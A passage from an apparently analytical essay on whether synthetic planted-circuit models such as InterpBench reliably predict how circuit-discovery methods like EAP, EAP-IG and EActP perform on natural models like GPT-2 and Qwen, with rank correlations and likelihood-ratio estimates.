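| InterpBench, mean of ten tasks | 86.7 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| InterpBench, worst task | 25.8 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 93.9 |
| IOI | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Greater-Than | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Docstring | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Acronyms | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 33.1 |

EAP does worse than EAP-IG on all ten InterpBench tasks and on three of the four natural ones, so in this experiment the synthetic ranking mostly held on natural models. However, EAP's low average on InterpBench comes from two tasks, where its circuits matched the full model 59% and 26% of the time. On the other eight, they matched at least 95% of the time. A researcher who tested EAP only on its worst task would have discarded a method that reaches 90% on IOI in GPT-2.

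Edge Subnetwork Probing had the opposite problem. It comfortably passed every InterpBench task and ranked second on average, but it ranked last on IOI and far behind the other methods on acronyms. Geng and colleagues limited its training to 300 updates, which may be too few for GPT-2, so the method itself might not be at fault. Either way, its InterpBench results did not predict its poor performance on these two tasks.

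The rank correlation between the InterpBench averages and the natural scores is 0.8 for Greater-Than, 0.4 for IOI and for Docstring, and −0.6 for acronyms. These correlations are very rough because they compare only four methods. The acronym circuits also consist of whole heads instead of edges. But the measure hardly changes between synthetic and natural models, so differences in the measure can't explain much of the disagreement, though they might in MIB.

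A synthetic model's training may also affect how easy it is to interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies model organisms, which are language models that researchers train to behave in undesired or unnatural ways so that they can test tools on them. It concludes that a model organism's interpretability depends strongly on the training method. Planted-circuit models are a different kind of testbed, but their small gradients may be a by-product of how they were trained.

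### Whether a low score is a real failure

EActP's results cast doubt on the third premise. The method ranked below random scores on the planted IOI model but first by CMD on GPT-2, and its low score on the planted model may come from a problem with the scoring or the answer key.

There are independent reasons to question InterpBench's known circuits. Geng and colleagues wanted to run these circuits with only their own edges intact, but found that copying the listed edges could leave out contributions that the circuit depends on. To reproduce the original behaviour, they had to keep every outgoing edge of every component in the circuit. This increased one circuit from 30 edges to 587, and the other nine from 9–20 edges to 72–177.

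Those figures exaggerate the problem, because Geng and colleagues count a head's query, key and value inputs separately, and many of the added edges may carry nothing important. But the training procedure for planted models patches only whole components. It forces the right components to matter and the others not to, but it doesn't directly control which connections between the right components carry the information. A method's edge AUROC therefore depends partly on connections that the training didn't enforce.

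Geng and colleagues left out InterpBench's IOI model because they could not resolve this problem. Mueller and colleagues trained their own planted IOI model to a similar design, and that model is the only planted one on which anyone has scored EActP. This doesn't prove that EActP's score of 0.28 is wrong, but it makes the score weaker evidence about the method.

A circuit that works when judged by its components may barely work when judged by its edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five natural models in the Pythia family for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. Keeping all the outgoing edges of a circuit's components, instead of only the edges ACDC selected, raised the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

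The same experiment shows that a method can miss edges and still find a circuit that performs the computation. The circuits differed depending on whether the prompts used common or rare tokens, but edges found only in the rare-token circuits, for example, also helped with common tokens. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most of the conditions gave at least 99% of the circuit's performance. If a planted model has any of this redundancy, a method could lose points for leaving out listed edges even though its circuit works. The strictness loss stops components outside the circuit from acting as substitutes, but not components inside it from passing information along more than one route.

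### How much a pass or a fail is worth

MIB's results make it possible to estimate how well the planted IOI model works for screening and for certification. The calculation needs a definition of passing and a definition of success. Suppose a method passes if its AUROC on the planted model is at least 0.70, and is good on a natural model if its CMD for IOI is at most 0.10. The strength of the evidence is then a likelihood ratio:

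$$
\text{LR}_{\text{pass}} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not good})}, \qquad
\text{LR}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{not good})}{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{good})}.
$$

A pass multiplies the odds that a method is good by the first ratio, and a fail multiplies the odds that it is not good by the second. A ratio of 1 means that the result is uninformative. A test is useful for screening if the second ratio is high, and for certification if the first is high.

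Seven of the ten methods pass. The three that fail are NAP-IG, NAP and EActP.

| IOI in | Good methods that pass | Other methods that pass | Evidence from a pass | Evidence from a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.33 to 1 in favour | 2 to 1 against |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 3 of 3 | 4 of 7 | 1.75 to 1 in favour | no good method failed |

Of the five methods that are good on GPT-2, one (EActP) fails on synthetic models, compared with two of the other five, which gives the ratio of 2 to 1. If a method starts with a 50% chance of being good on GPT-2, a fail lowers that chance to 33% and a pass raises it to 57%. A fail is therefore stronger evidence than a pass, as the screening argument would suggest, but it is much too weak to justify rejecting a method outright.

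On Qwen, the ratio for a fail is infinite because no good method failed, but three good methods are too few to take this literally. Adding half a method to each of the four groups, a common correction for small samples, lowers the ratio to 3.5.

These numbers are also compatible with a planted model that carries no information. If seven of the ten methods were chosen at random to pass, the good methods would do at least as well as they did on GPT-2 50% of the time, and at least as well as they did on Qwen 29% of the time. Five of the seven methods that pass are versions of EAP, so there is even less independent data than the number of methods suggests.

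The results depend heavily on the passing mark. With a mark of 0.75, only three methods pass and just one of them is good on GPT-2, so passing would count as evidence against a method. With a mark of 0.60, NAP-IG also passes, and four in five of the methods that pass are good on GPT-2, as are four in five of those that fail.

The definition of success matters on Qwen but not on GPT-2, where any CMD limit from 0.03 to 0.26 picks out the same five methods. With a limit of 0.18 on Qwen, all six good methods would pass on the planted model, as would one of the four bad ones (IFR). A good method would then be four times as likely to pass as a bad one. The three methods that fail on the planted model are among the four worst on Qwen. This is the best result for screening in the data, but choosing the limit after seeing the scores makes it look better than it is.

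EActP is the only false rejection on GPT-2. Every other method that fails on the planted model is also bad on GPT-2. If EActP's low AUROC turns out to be a scoring error, the planted model will look like a better screen.

The three misleading passes on GPT-2 are IFR and the versions of EAP with mean and optimal ablation, which are also the only three methods that look for circuits without a counterfactual prompt. Of the seven methods that use one, four pass, and all four are good on GPT-2 and three of them on Qwen. A pass on a planted model may therefore mean much more for methods that use counterfactual prompts. This pattern was noticed after the fact in a handful of methods, so somebody would have to test it on new ones.

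### Ways to make rejection safer

One way to avoid throwing out good methods is to reject a method only if it fails on several different testbeds. This rule would keep EAP, because it did well when Tan and colleagues reran it on models from the InterpBench collection, and it passes on the planted IOI model. The rule would also keep ACDC despite its bad result on the reversal program.

A rule that rejects only methods that fail on two testbeds would reject few methods. The GPT-2 figures imply that 20% of good methods and 40% of the others fail on one testbed. If a second testbed had the same failure rates and were independent of the first, 4% of good methods and 16% of the others would fail on both. Failing twice would then be 4-to-1 evidence that a method isn't good, but the rule would let through 84% of the methods that deserve rejection. In practice, the testbeds aren't independent, especially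 if they come from the same training procedure or have the same circuits, so the evidence would be weaker than 4 to 1.

Another option is to find out why the method failed before rejecting it. ACDC recovered the reversal circuit perfectly with zero ablation, so its low score with counterfactual ablation was due more to the choice of ablation than to its search. For EAP, one could replace the cross-entropy loss with a logit difference and see whether recovery improves. Such checks take little compute on small models. But people who like a method can always think of an excuse for its failure, so an explanation should count only if it makes a new prediction that comes true, such as that EAP will improve when the loss changes.

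One could also reject only methods that do no better than random. This sounds like the most cautious rule, but it doesn't help on GPT-2. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.44 on the planted model, and the two methods below that are NAP, which is bad on GPT-2, and EActP, which is the best there. One in five good methods fails, and so does one in five of the others, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. (On Qwen, both methods are bad.)

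The rule also fails for scores far below chance, which don't show that a method found nothing. NAP and EActP would both pass if their rankings were reversed, so scores that low are a reason to look for a sign error or a mistake in the answer key.

### Whether better synthetic models would settle the matter

Zach Furman has warned that interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves because their field has no equivalent of the public benchmarks used in the rest of machine learning, where a single number quickly reveals bad ideas. His example was an experiment in which researchers applied standard neuroscience tools to the 6502, an old microprocessor whose workings are completely known. The tools produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip processes information.

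Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who came up with the idea for InterpBench, replied that this is a reason to require tests on models with a known ground truth. If a method must first find the right answer on such a model, researchers only have to make the test model realistic enough, rather than worry about every possible source of error separately. He thinks this approach could plausibly lead to progress if it were executed better than it was in InterpBench.

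Furman agreed that the direction is valuable but doubted it is a complete answer. If researchers train a model realistically, they can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected. If they force it to learn a particular algorithm, they have to worry about whether the algorithm and the training are realistic. He concluded that people can't simply try to raise their score on InterpBench as they can on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and that they still need ordinary scientific care.

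The two don't disagree by much, and Furman's dilemma applies to screening as well as to certification. If it's unclear what the synthetic model learned, the test may not measure failure correctly, as with the InterpBench edges that Geng and colleagues had to add. If the model's training was unrealistic, it may not be easier than a natural model, as with EAP and small gradients. Garriga-Alonso could be right that a better model would avoid both problems, but to show that it had, someone would need to run many methods on both it and natural models and compare the results.

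Gupta, who led the work on InterpBench and no longer considers it useful, is much more pessimistic than either of them. He points out that one would have to add superposition between components artificially, and he thinks that circuit discovery based on activations is "doomed". The second claim goes well beyond the evidence from MIB, where several such methods find very faithful circuits for IOI even in Llama. It also concerns a different question, which is whether the approach can work at all. If it cannot, even a good screening test for circuit-discovery methods would be of little use.

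Mueller and colleagues report AUROC on the planted model alongside CMD and CPR on natural models, and don't combine them into an overall score. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding, testing and applying circuits, also reports several diagnostics separately because they need not agree. These include how much of the behaviour a circuit recovers, how far its components overlap with another circuit's, and how useful it is in applications. Separate reporting avoids false precision, but anyone choosing a method still has to decide how much weight to give each number.

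### Choosing a method

A method that passes on a synthetic model is worth trying on a natural one, but the pass shouldn't raise confidence in it much, particularly if the method doesn't use counterfactual prompts. The test on the natural model should be as close as possible to the intended use. For example, someone who wants small arithmetic circuits in Llama will learn more from a quick faithfulness test of such circuits in Llama than from many tests on models with planted circuits.

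Synthetic models are still useful for interpreting negative results, and natural models can't easily replace them for this purpose. If a method finds no difference between two computations in a natural model, either there is none or the method can't detect it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found no reliable evidence that Pythia handles rare and common tokens differently. As a check, it trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and answering from memory. In six of these transformers, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the discovery procedure found different circuits. This makes the negative result on Pythia more credible, because the same procedure can find a difference when there is one.

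A user with several methods to choose from can reasonably drop one that fails on a synthetic model, even if the evidence against it is only 2 to 1. Someone who dropped EActP and used EAP-IG-inputs on GPT-2 instead would have ended up with a CMD of 0.03 rather than 0.02. Keeping a bad method because it passed can do much more harm, since IFR's CMD on the same task is 0.42. But the developer of a new method could end up abandoning something that works. Before giving up on a method, developers should check the sign of the scores, the loss, the ablation and the number of examples, then try the method on other synthetic models and at least one natural model.

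A narrow lead on a single synthetic model is best ignored. On the planted IOI model, even the 0.05 lead of EAP with mean ablation over EAP with counterfactual ablation was misleading, because CMD ranks the two in the opposite order on every natural model and task in MIB. A small lead deserves more attention if it recurs across many models with different circuits, especially if the two methods differ in only one respect. EAP-IG beat EAP on all ten of Geng and colleagues' InterpBench tasks, though by less than two percentage points on four of them, and it also beat EAP on three of the four natural tasks.
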